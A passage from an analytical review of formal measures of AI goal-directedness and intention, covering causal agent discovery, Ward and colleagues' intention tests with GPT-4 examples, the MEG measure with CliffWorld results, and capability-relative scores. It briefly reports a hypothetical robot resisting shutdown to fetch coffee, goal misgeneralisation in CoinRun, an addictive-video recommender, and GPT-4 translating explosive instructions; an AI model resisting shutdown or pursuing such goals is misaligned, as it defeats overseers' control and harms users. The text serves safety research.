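Another case is the actor-critic design in reinforcement learning, in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those estimates to choose an action. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its goal, the diagram wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had given a model like this as a reason to doubt such diagrams. The procedure avoids the mistake by identifying both the actor and the critic as agents. The actor's rule adapts to changes in how the critic's estimates determine the actor's score, and the critic's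 rule adapts to changes in how actions lead to rewards. A coarser diagram that merges the two shows a single agent with an incentive to influence the reward.

The procedure also finds one agent where a system makes two decisions that a human can override, and none in a simple chain where $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$. It fails in two cases that break the first assumption. When a human and a robot share a utility function, it merges them into one agent. When one agent's choice affects another agent's utility but not its own, it misses the first agent and classifies that agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

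The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes, even when all the assumptions hold. A diagram might include a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. The blueprint is then a decision and correctness is the utility. Removing only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing only correctness makes it the utility. Each description is reasonable, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility is relative to the choice of variables.

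### Frozen policies and language models

If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, its thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room gets cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy stays the same even if its actions start having different effects. The policy alone is therefore not generally an agent, but the training process is, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

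On this view, AlphaGo's policy network is not an agent, although the intentional stance works well for predicting its moves. We also can't infer much about whether a frozen policy is safe from this classification, because a policy that learned to pursue something harmful can keep doing so competently as long as its actions have the same effects as in training.

Language models are a harder case because their weights are usually frozen when people use them, but what they do depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose a model has been opening a door with the right-hand button, and it switches to the left one when we add to the prompt that someone has swapped the buttons. Whether its policy has adapted depends on what we mean by "policy". If we mean the whole mapping from prompts to responses, the policy is the same as before, and the information about the swap was just another observation. The policy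 has changed if we mean how the model behaves given this prompt, and it changed because the model's actions now have different consequences.

The second reading fits the repeated mouse experiment well. A model whose prompt includes a transcript of earlier rounds can learn, without retraining, that the cheese has moved. But this reading would also count some simple devices as agents. A thermostat with a sensor that detects whether it controls a heater or a cooler would adapt too, though only to the one change its designers foresaw. The number of kinds of change a system can adapt to therefore seems important, and the original definition does not measure it.

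In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make the definition a matter of degree. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They judge that the thermostat does not adapt at all. Language models get the lowest positive grade, "contextual", because they respond to the conversation without changing their parameters. A robotic gripper that updates its policy after failed grasps ranks higher, and humans rank highest because they can reconsider their whole strategy. These grades are judgements in a position paper, not measurements. The researchers also describe a language model's knowledge of outcomes as mere correlation between prompts and responses, so it is unclear how well they think such a model could track a real change in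 the effects of its actions.

### Arbitrary labels and yes-or-no answers

MacDermott and colleagues criticise this approach in an appendix to their own paper. Two of them, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had also worked on the original approach.

MacDermott and colleagues' main objection is that nothing in the theory determines which variables are mechanisms. They say that their own example, a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, except that none of its variables are labelled as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanism labels, even though they consider the two models essentially the same. The same problem arises in practice when deciding whether a prompt is an observation or part of a language model's policy.

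Ryan Carey had touched on the same issue in a comment on the forum post about the paper by Kenton and colleagues. He wrote that the idea works well when the variables divide neatly into mechanisms and ordinary variables.

The original paper contains a partial answer. A mechanism stays the same from round to round, which gives a system time to adapt to it, whereas an ordinary variable takes a new value in each round. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues show how to convert one kind of diagram into the other for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They start with two rounds, where the second round's policy depends on the first round's choice and payoff. They then leave out that choice and payoff, so that an arrow runs directly from the payoff mechanism to the later policy, and merge the two rounds into one diagram.

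This makes the label much less arbitrary for a system that acts repeatedly and learns between rounds. It helps less with a single decision, or with a language model that reads about a change and responds to it in the same conversation.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm looks for the agent's utility among the variables, whereas on Dennett's view the observer hypothesises a utility in order to predict behaviour. They also object to the algorithm's yes-or-no answer, because Dennett's view makes agency a matter of degree. The algorithm draws the same arrow for a mouse that slightly changes its habits when the cheese moves as for one that reverses them completely. The grades from Miehling and colleagues allow for differences of degree but don't include a formula.

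MacDermott and colleagues' last complaint is that the algorithm is theoretical and people can't apply it in practice. Kenton's suggestions about efficiency would reduce the number of experiments, but a tester would still need a way to change one mechanism of a real system while holding the rest fixed. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their own measure may not generalise beyond the situations in which someone computed it. They suggest that applying it to a system's behaviour under interventions might solve this. The causal test has the advantage of examining such behaviour from the start.

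### Inferring what a system intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, apply the idea of adaptation to trained systems. To test whether a system intends an outcome, they guarantee that outcome and see whether the system still acts. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

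Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative that it could have followed, and $U$ its total utility. Let $Y$ be a set of variables whose outcomes the system might be aiming at, and $W$ the circumstances in which it might be aiming at them. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the variables in $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. If the condition holds, the system had no reason to prefer $\pi$ apart from its effect on those variables. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller sets satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car from $Y$.

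Suppose a recommender always shows addictive videos and the user always watches them, which gives the system a utility of 1. Half of all users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, so showing only comedies would give an expected utility of 0.5. If users were certain to watch whatever the system showed them, comedies would also give 1. The condition therefore holds, and the system intends users to watch. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the system gets its reward but does not intend this outcome, because it would have happened under any policy.

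The definition also covers outcomes that are means to an end. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were certain to stay on anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

Since observers rarely know a system's utility function or beliefs, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. The observer fixes the outcome in the real environment, and the system counts as having intended that outcome if its policy changes. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility. Without these conditions, almost anything that adapts may count as having intentions under the behavioural definition.

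Their reinforcement-learning example uses existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run there and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, learned to collect them wherever they were. Ward and colleagues consider putting a coin directly in front of each agent. The first still runs to the end, so it was not running there to get the coin. The second no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They ran no new trials and give no success rates. They also say that checking every smaller set of outcomes, as their definition requires, is impractical.

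The CoinRun result is hard to reconcile with the verdict on frozen policies. The second agent can see the coin, so a frozen network could produce both kinds of behaviour by applying the same mapping to different images. On the strict reading, its policy has not changed, so it has neither agency nor intentions. Ward and colleagues treat different behaviour in a changed environment as a different policy. This makes the test usable, but it is a weaker requirement than Kenton and colleagues imposed on the thermostat.

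Ward and colleagues make a similar choice for OpenAI's GPT-4, counting its policy as changed if its responses differ in meaning. In one example, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends aspirin for anyone who isn't allergic to it. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

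In another demonstration, Ward and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. Asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, it agrees. If the user has suggested an apple, it keeps hinting at bananas, so it was not merely trying to get the user to name a fruit. Ward and colleagues then tell it that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first hints at monkeys and, once the user has mentioned one, moves on to bananas. They count getting the user to say "monkey" as an intended means of getting the user to say "banana".

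These examples are illustrations, with one printed exchange per condition and no repeated trials or rates. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 does not drop its goal whenever the user names a food. The aspirin example has no such control. Repeating the question many times, with and without an added irrelevant sentence, would show how often the advice changes for other reasons. Someone also has to judge whether two responses differ in meaning. GPT-4's response to the apple differed from its first response, and it counts as the same policy only because a reader can see that GPT-4 was still pursuing the same word.

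Ward and colleagues doubt the result of their last demonstration. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when a user asks it to, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make C-4. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. They also suggest that it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4, in which case the intention may have been real.

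The test can't distinguish between them, because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. Interventions made in words generally have this problem. An experiment closer to the mouse experiment would keep the wording of the request fixed, change the consequences of the model's actions, and let the model discover the change from the results of earlier rounds.

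## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure goal-directedness with a number instead of a yes or no, without depending on which variables someone had labelled as mechanisms. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of competence, and the other gives every available action the same probability. MEG is how much more accurate the goal-based prediction is.

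### The most random policy that does equally well

We can't predict what an imperfect system will do from its goal alone. If we know that a mouse wants cheese and gets it 80% of the time, we still have to guess when it will make mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assumed that a planner errs with the same probability at every step. MacDermott and colleagues instead use the *principle of maximum entropy*, under which a forecaster who knows only certain facts chooses the most random distribution consistent with them. Entropy measures how unpredictable the system's choices are. It is zero if the system always does the same thing in the same situation, and highest if all its options are equally likely.

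Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give one justification for the principle. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts, the forecaster who chose the most random one has the smallest expected loss. They also explain why the entropy should cover only the system's choices, given what it knew when it made them. Also counting the randomness of what happens afterwards would bias the forecast towards actions with uncertain outcomes, such as a mouse stepping onto an icy floor.

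In MEG, the only fact the forecaster knows is how well the system does. For each expected utility that some policy can attain, from the worst to the best, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains exactly that value. Together these policies form a set $\Pi_U$, with one forecast for each level of competence at the goal $U$. The tester finds the forecast that best predicts the observed policy $\pi$ and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

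$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(d_t \mid o_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here $d_t$ is the system's choice at step $t$, $o_t$ is what it observes before choosing, and $n_t$ is the number of options. The expectation averages over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. A tester who has only records of behaviour can average over the records instead.

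### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

Take the earlier mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, where getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single choice like this, the most random policy with a given expected utility has the form

$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. When $\beta = 0$, the forecast gives the mouse a 50% chance of going to the cheese, and this chance rises as $\beta$ grows. To match the real mouse, we need $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so $\beta = \log 2$.

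This forecast gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. A coin toss gives them $\log \frac12 = -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an infinite $\beta$, an average log-probability of 0 and a MEG of 0.69. Near the top of the scale, a few errors lower MEG sharply. A mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time has a MEG of 0.37.

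MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. For the 80% mouse, twenty independent choices favour the goal-based forecast by odds of about 47 to 1, averaged on a log scale. For the mouse that never misses, each choice doubles the odds.

### From one choice to many

In an environment with several steps, a choice also affects which choices come later. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in an MDP there is exactly one most random policy for each attainable expected utility, and that it is *soft-optimal*. Such a policy chooses action $d$ in state $s$ with probability

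$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_t(d, s))}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, Q_t(d', s))}$$

where $Q_t(d,s)$ is the value of taking that action at step $t$. At the last step this is just the expected utility. At earlier steps, with $s'$ as the next state,

$$Q_t(d, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, Q_{t+1}(d', s'))\right]$$

The logarithm of the sum acts as a smoothed maximum. When $\beta$ is large and positive, it is close to the value of the best next action. A smaller positive $\beta$ adds a bonus for reaching states where several actions are about equally good. A program computes these values backwards from the last step.

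The only unknown is $\beta$, and Algorithm 1 finds it by trial and correction:

1. Start with some value of $\beta$ and compute the soft-optimal policy for it.
2. Work out the expected utility of that policy, and subtract it from the expected utility of the observed policy.
3. Multiply the difference by a step size, add it to $\beta$, and repeat until $\beta$ settles.
4. Return the accuracy of the final forecast minus the accuracy of uniform guessing.

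The observed mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, so starting from $\beta = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first correction is 0.6. A forecast mouse with $\beta = 0.6$ has an expected utility of 0.54, so the next correction is 0.06. $\beta$ takes the values 0, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68 as it approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Accuracy is a concave function of $\beta$, so the search can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. If the observed policy is perfect, $\beta$ increases without limit, but the score still approaches the correct finite value.

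Most of this approach comes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart introduced to infer rewards from demonstrations. As Gleave and Toyer describe it, the method finds the most random policy that matches the demonstrator on a list of features, such as how often a driver brakes, and interprets the weights on those features as a reward. It treats departures from the best action as random mistakes, so it can learn from people even though they make many mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues use utility as the only feature and vary how much of it the policy must obtain.

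### What leaves the score unchanged

A utility function has no natural units, so a mouse should not become more goal-directed when a tester writes +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1. Its score would change if the tester put the utility directly into Ziebart's formula. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability would improve from −0.13 to −0.018. For the 80% mouse, it would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss. MEG avoids this problem because the best $\beta$ halves when the utilities double, so the forecast stays the same. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the forecast either.

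The same proof covers multiplying the utility function by a negative number. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 with respect to getting it, with $\beta = -\log 2$. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG indicates how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that avoiding cheese so consistently is no accident. They note that anyone who disagrees can give the score a minus sign whenever a policy does worse than random. Adding the minus sign would be safer for a tester who wants to know what a system is likely to bring about.

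MEG is never negative, because uniform guessing is always one of the available forecasts. It is at most the sum of $\log n_t$ over all the choices, and a policy reaches this limit if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. The limit grows with the number of choices, so a system can score higher just because its task is longer. Testers have to adjust for this when they compare a five-step task with a fifty-step one.

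MEG is zero if nothing the system does affects the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing. This solves the problem of the constant reward from Ng and Russell's work, since every policy is optimal for that reward but has a MEG of zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find this unsatisfying. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, where a determined search and aimless wandering both score zero. They argue that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese, because zero is also the highest score available. It seems more natural to say that this maze gives no evidence either way and that the tester should use a different one. In their other example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. They think the result may depend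 on whether the modeller counts the mouse as affecting its utility. But the definition gives zero however the modeller draws the diagram, because all policies have the same expected utility.

### Equal performance, equal score

For a given MDP and utility function, any two policies with the same expected utility have the same MEG, however differently they behave. This follows from Algorithm 1, though MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss it. At $\beta = 0$ the forecast is uniform guessing, and every policy scores zero. As $\beta$ changes, the forecast's accuracy changes at a rate equal to the difference in step 2, which depends on the observed policy only through its expected utility.

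A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on, scores 0.19. So does a mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the right but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. A mouse that always turns left scores zero because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. This last result is a strength of the measure, because the mouse's behaviour is perfectly predictable but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict it.

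MEG for a known utility ranks policies that do better than chance exactly by performance, so it does not separate goal-directedness from competence, as a measure of goal-directedness should. A clumsy mouse doing its best scores lower than a nimble one that makes little effort. Unlike a plain performance score, MEG converts performance into evidence on a scale that does not depend on the units of utility. But it can't show how much of a system's failure is due to lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) later addressed this by comparing a model's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

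### When the goal is unknown

A tester may suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore extend MEG to a whole class of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ by taking the highest score that any of them gives:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

The tester usually specifies the class of utility functions by naming target variables and allowing every utility function over them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three functions: one ranks getting the cheese higher, one ranks it lower, and one ranks both outcomes equally. If a system takes instructions, the target variables have to include the instruction. A robot that fetches tea for one person and coffee for another may seem to have no preference between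 drinks until the tester also looks at what each person ordered.

For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function by a neural network and adjust its parameters along with $\beta$. This search may stop at a local optimum, so the score is a lower bound on MEG. A low score may therefore mean only that the search failed to find a goal that predicts the behaviour well. If the program must also estimate the values of actions by sampling, the bound is only approximate.

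This version is less closely tied to performance on one task. A flexible class of utility functions includes some that reward being in any particular place, so the score depends on where the system spends its time. But the score is less informative about what the goal is, since several utility functions may predict the same behaviour almost equally well.

### Means that look like ends

An agent often has to bring about one thing to get another, but it doesn't always appear goal-directed towards the intermediate step. The mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 with respect to the cheese but zero with respect to its own final position, because the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and so the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side.

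The result is different if the intermediate variables carry all the relevant information. MacDermott and colleagues prove what they call the *pseudo-terminal goals* theorem. Let $D$ be the system's decisions, $T$ a later target and $S$ some variables in between. If knowing $S$ makes $D$ irrelevant to predicting $T$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \leq \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

The mouse's position and the cheese's location together meet this condition, but the mouse's position alone doesn't. The mouse's MEG with respect to the pair is 0.69.

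The theorem holds because any utility function over $T$ can be converted into one over $S$ by giving each value of $S$ the average utility that follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both lead to the same set of forecasts. Any forecast from a goal about $T$ can therefore also come from some goal about $S$.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a system with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. If so, a tester can find evidence of the goal without waiting a week. But the tester's description of tomorrow has to include everything through which today's actions could affect next week. This is easy in a small MDP, where the state contains all of this by definition, and very hard for a system acting in the world. The theorem also means that we can't tell from a high score whether the system wants something for its own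 sake or only as a means.

### A walk beside a cliff

The experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than its action would. The reward is -1 for each step, -10 for a cliff square and 10 for the goal square.

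In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four. They computed an optimal policy for each version and scored it twice, once using the true reward and once using a neural network that could represent many utility functions over the squares. The ranges are the paper's two-sigma error bars, which reflect different random starting points for the network. The scores for the true reward involve no randomness.

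| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

According to MacDermott and colleagues, the score in the true-reward column falls because more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. They describe the score as decreasing and do not discuss its rise from three squares to four, although that rise can't be noise. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does.

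That result is reasonable for a measure of evidence, but we should be cautious about inferring a goal from the best-fitting utility function. The search would have attributed a narrower goal to a policy that was optimal for the whole region. If someone blocked the nearest squares, the true reward would correctly predict that the agent would go to the others, while the better-scoring function would not.

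The top row of the table also shows that the search can miss the maximum. A network of this size should be able to represent the true reward over forty squares almost exactly, so the maximum is at least about 37.8. The search found only 34.3, and even the top of its error bar is below 37.8.

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored epsilon-greedy policies with values of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

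| $\epsilon$ | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

As MacDermott and colleagues expected, both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. The true-reward score rises very slightly at the end. Perhaps the policy with $\epsilon = 0.9$ did a little worse than random, which MEG would count as goal-directedness because it is never negative.

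### Why does a 90% greedy policy score so low?

At the top of the table, a policy that acts greedily nine times out of ten scores a surprisingly low 2.4 on the true reward, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy on the one-square task. Yet the same policy scores 26.1 in the unknown-utility search, so its behaviour is still easy to predict from some goal. MacDermott and colleagues do not explain the gap, which may arise because epsilon-greedy and soft-optimal policies make different mistakes.

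An epsilon-greedy policy errs as often beside a cliff as in an open field, while a soft-optimal policy errs less often when a mistake would lose more utility. Suppose a system makes ten choices between a right and a wrong option, and errs 10% of the time in each. If all ten mistakes lose the same amount of utility, the best forecast has the same error rate as the system, and MEG is 3.7 out of a possible 6.9. Now suppose one mistake loses a hundred times as much utility as each of the others. A soft-optimal policy seldom makes that mistake, so it can do as badly as the system only by being almost random in the other nine choices. The best forecast gives a 6% chance of error in the high-stakes choice and 49% in each of the others. MEG falls to about 0.45, although the system's behavior hasn't changed.

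Something similar probably happens in CliffWorld. The wind blows towards the cliff, so random errors near it could remove much of a mostly greedy agent's advantage over a random one. The forecast with the same expected utility would then be far more random than the agent. The unknown-utility search avoids this because it can find a utility function under which mistakes reduce utility by about the same amount everywhere. With four possible moves, a 10% error rate should leave roughly 70% of the maximum score if the forecast predicts the errors well, and 26.1 is 69% of 37.8.

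MacDermott and colleagues could easily check this explanation by lowering the penalty for the cliff squares to 1 and testing policies with the same error rate. If the explanation is right, the true-reward score should move much closer to the unknown-utility score. They could also compare an epsilon-greedy policy with a soft-optimal one that earns the same reward. The two policies would have identical true-reward scores, but their unknown-utility scores should differ.

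If the explanation is right, a low score for a known goal can mean that a system pursues that goal but makes errors that the forecast does not account for. Orseau and colleagues' planner, which errs at a constant rate, would predict this agent very well. It would be worse at predicting an agent that errs only where mistakes don't affect its goal. Neither group tested which kind of error trained systems make.

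MacDermott and colleagues constructed the policies in both tables by computing them from a known reward and then adding noise, on a grid small enough for a laptop. The results show that the algorithms run and that the scores move roughly as the theory predicts, but not what we would learn from applying MEG to a network that learned its behaviour in training and whose goal nobody knows beforehand.

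### Variables, access and cost

The choice of target variables can make MEG meaningless, and MacDermott and colleagues give language models as an example. Suppose a tester scores a model against the text it produces and allows any utility function over prompts and text. One such function sets each token's utility to the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce it. The soft-optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ for this function is the model itself, so no other policy can predict its text better. The score for each token is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the model's choice, so it measures only how little randomness there is in the text. Any model that always gives the same response to the same prompt gets the maximum score, including one that answers every question with the same word.

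This is another case of Shah's made-to-measure utility function. To get a meaningful score, the tester has to choose targets that the text affects, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys something, but may then leave out the variable that the system's goal depends on. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score shows a lack of evidence from the chosen variables, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. The score may also change if the tester records how much cheese the mouse gets instead of just whether it gets any.

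Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish the goal of eating this piece of cheese from the goal of eating any cheese, or the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin. MEG can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same forecasts in the tester's environment. If the maze contains only one piece of cheese, "this piece" and "any piece" get the same score, and only a maze with more cheese could separate them. This won't matter for many purposes, but it will if the system is later used where the two goals lead to different actions.

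Computing MEG also requires access to the environment, though not a full causal model of it. The tester must be able to run other policies and observe the results, because the forecasts depend on what those policies would achieve. To test a recommender, someone would have to try different suggestions on users, or build a simulation of users accurate enough to replace them, because records of its past suggestions are not enough.

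The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. In its basic form, the algorithm computes the value of every action in every state, and repeats this each time it adjusts $\beta$. This is easy for forty squares, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible texts of just two tokens. MacDermott and colleagues say that the computation may well be intractable for large problems, although approximations with neural networks might help.

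Other agents make the computation harder still. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that compete for the same cheese and can react to each other's actions. The best policy for each mouse depends on the other's policy, and the computation required by known methods for solving such games grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A tester could hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment, but the score would then apply only to a mouse facing a rival with that policy.

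No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply MEG to a trained network. Two later studies of language models use other measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores performance relative to capability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent in a gridworld takes an optimal action and how far its action probabilities are from those of an optimal policy. The gridworld study would have been well suited to MEG, because the environment is small and the researchers had already estimated the agent's policy from repeated runs. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG to a network's internals by allowing utility functions that take its hidden states as input.

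### Many random goals instead of one

Xu and Rivera ask whether a policy is optimal, or nearly so, for an unusually large share of random reward functions, which avoids choosing a goal or a list of target variables. MEG instead measures how well one particular utility function predicts a policy. Xu and Rivera's toy environments have ten states and four actions, so there are $4^{10}$ possible policies, or about a million. If optimising a random reward produced a given policy once in 100,000 tries, that policy would score about 10, because picking policies at random would produce it only once in a million.

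Xu and Rivera give a special role to sparse rewards, which are given in only a few places. Such rewards are simple to specify, so it is harder to fit one to arbitrary behaviour. A policy that is optimal for a sparse reward may also have to plan many steps ahead to reach it. They also argue that short-sighted policies will score low. If one immediate reward is so large that little else matters, many policies that collect it are about equally good, so each is a less likely result of optimising that reward. This resembles MacDermott and colleagues' explanation of why an easy task gives little evidence.

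Xu and Rivera's toy tests support only part of this. The classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones, but combining several features improved their accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a neural network did hardly better than logistic regression. The features and classifiers were not good enough to separate sparse rewards from dense ones, the comparison meant to detect far-sighted planning.

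In another test on the simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera took policies trained to drive passengers and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. These damaged policies should have scored lower, but the classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera then changed every action in each of these policies by swapping the six possible actions in pairs, so that a moving taxi still moved and a stationary one still stayed put. The ratings did not change. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring how often a policy stays in the same state.

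The damage followed a definition of incoherence from the researcher John Wentworth, which Xu and Rivera had doubts about. By a related measure, an ordinary taxi policy became less coherent the longer they trained it. But under almost any definition, a taxi that drives in circles is unlikely to be goal-directed. This result, which is in the appendix, is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that the classifiers "properly measure a consistent property that is goal-directedness".

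Xu and Rivera propose inferring a language model's goal-directedness from its internal activations. They tested their classifier on models they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems and on one trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from comparisons between pairs of responses. They consider this method's training signal sparse because it provides one update per text instead of one per token. The classifier labelled the preference-trained model as sparsely trained with about 66% accuracy, a result they call tentative. They suggest that companies could eventually include such tests when evaluating new models for dangerous capabilities, but only after much more research.

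They also speculate that ordinary pre-training, which corrects a model at every token, might produce a system that understands instructions without being goal-directed. Their classifiers can't test this, because they detect only how sparse the training signal was. Xu and Rivera acknowledge the general problem that a measure is circular if it assumes certain kinds of training produce goal-directed systems.

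## Do language models use the capabilities they have?

When a system fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. MEG can't distinguish these cases for a known goal, because it gives the same score to any two policies that perform equally well. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025), Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish them by measuring how much of its ability a model applies to the goal in its prompt. They say earlier measures don't separate goal-directedness from competence.

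### Performance as a share of capability

Everitt and colleagues first test a model's capabilities on small tasks. From the results they predict how well the model would do on a larger task if it used those capabilities fully. The model's goal-directedness (GD) is its actual performance as a share of that prediction, after subtracting from both what random behaviour would achieve:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

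Here $R$ is the task score, $\pi$ is what the model does, $\pi_0$ is random behaviour, and $\pi_c^*$ is what a system with the same capabilities $c$ would do if it used them fully.

Suppose a model has to build the highest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. It doesn't know the heights but can measure them imprecisely. The three possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so random pairs average 16. Suppose the small tasks show that the model measures well enough to find the best pair 80% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise. Its capabilities then predict an average of 17.6 cm. In the actual task it measures hastily, finds the best pair only half the time, and averages 17.0 cm. Its score is

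$$\frac{17.0 - 16}{17.6 - 16} = 0.625$$

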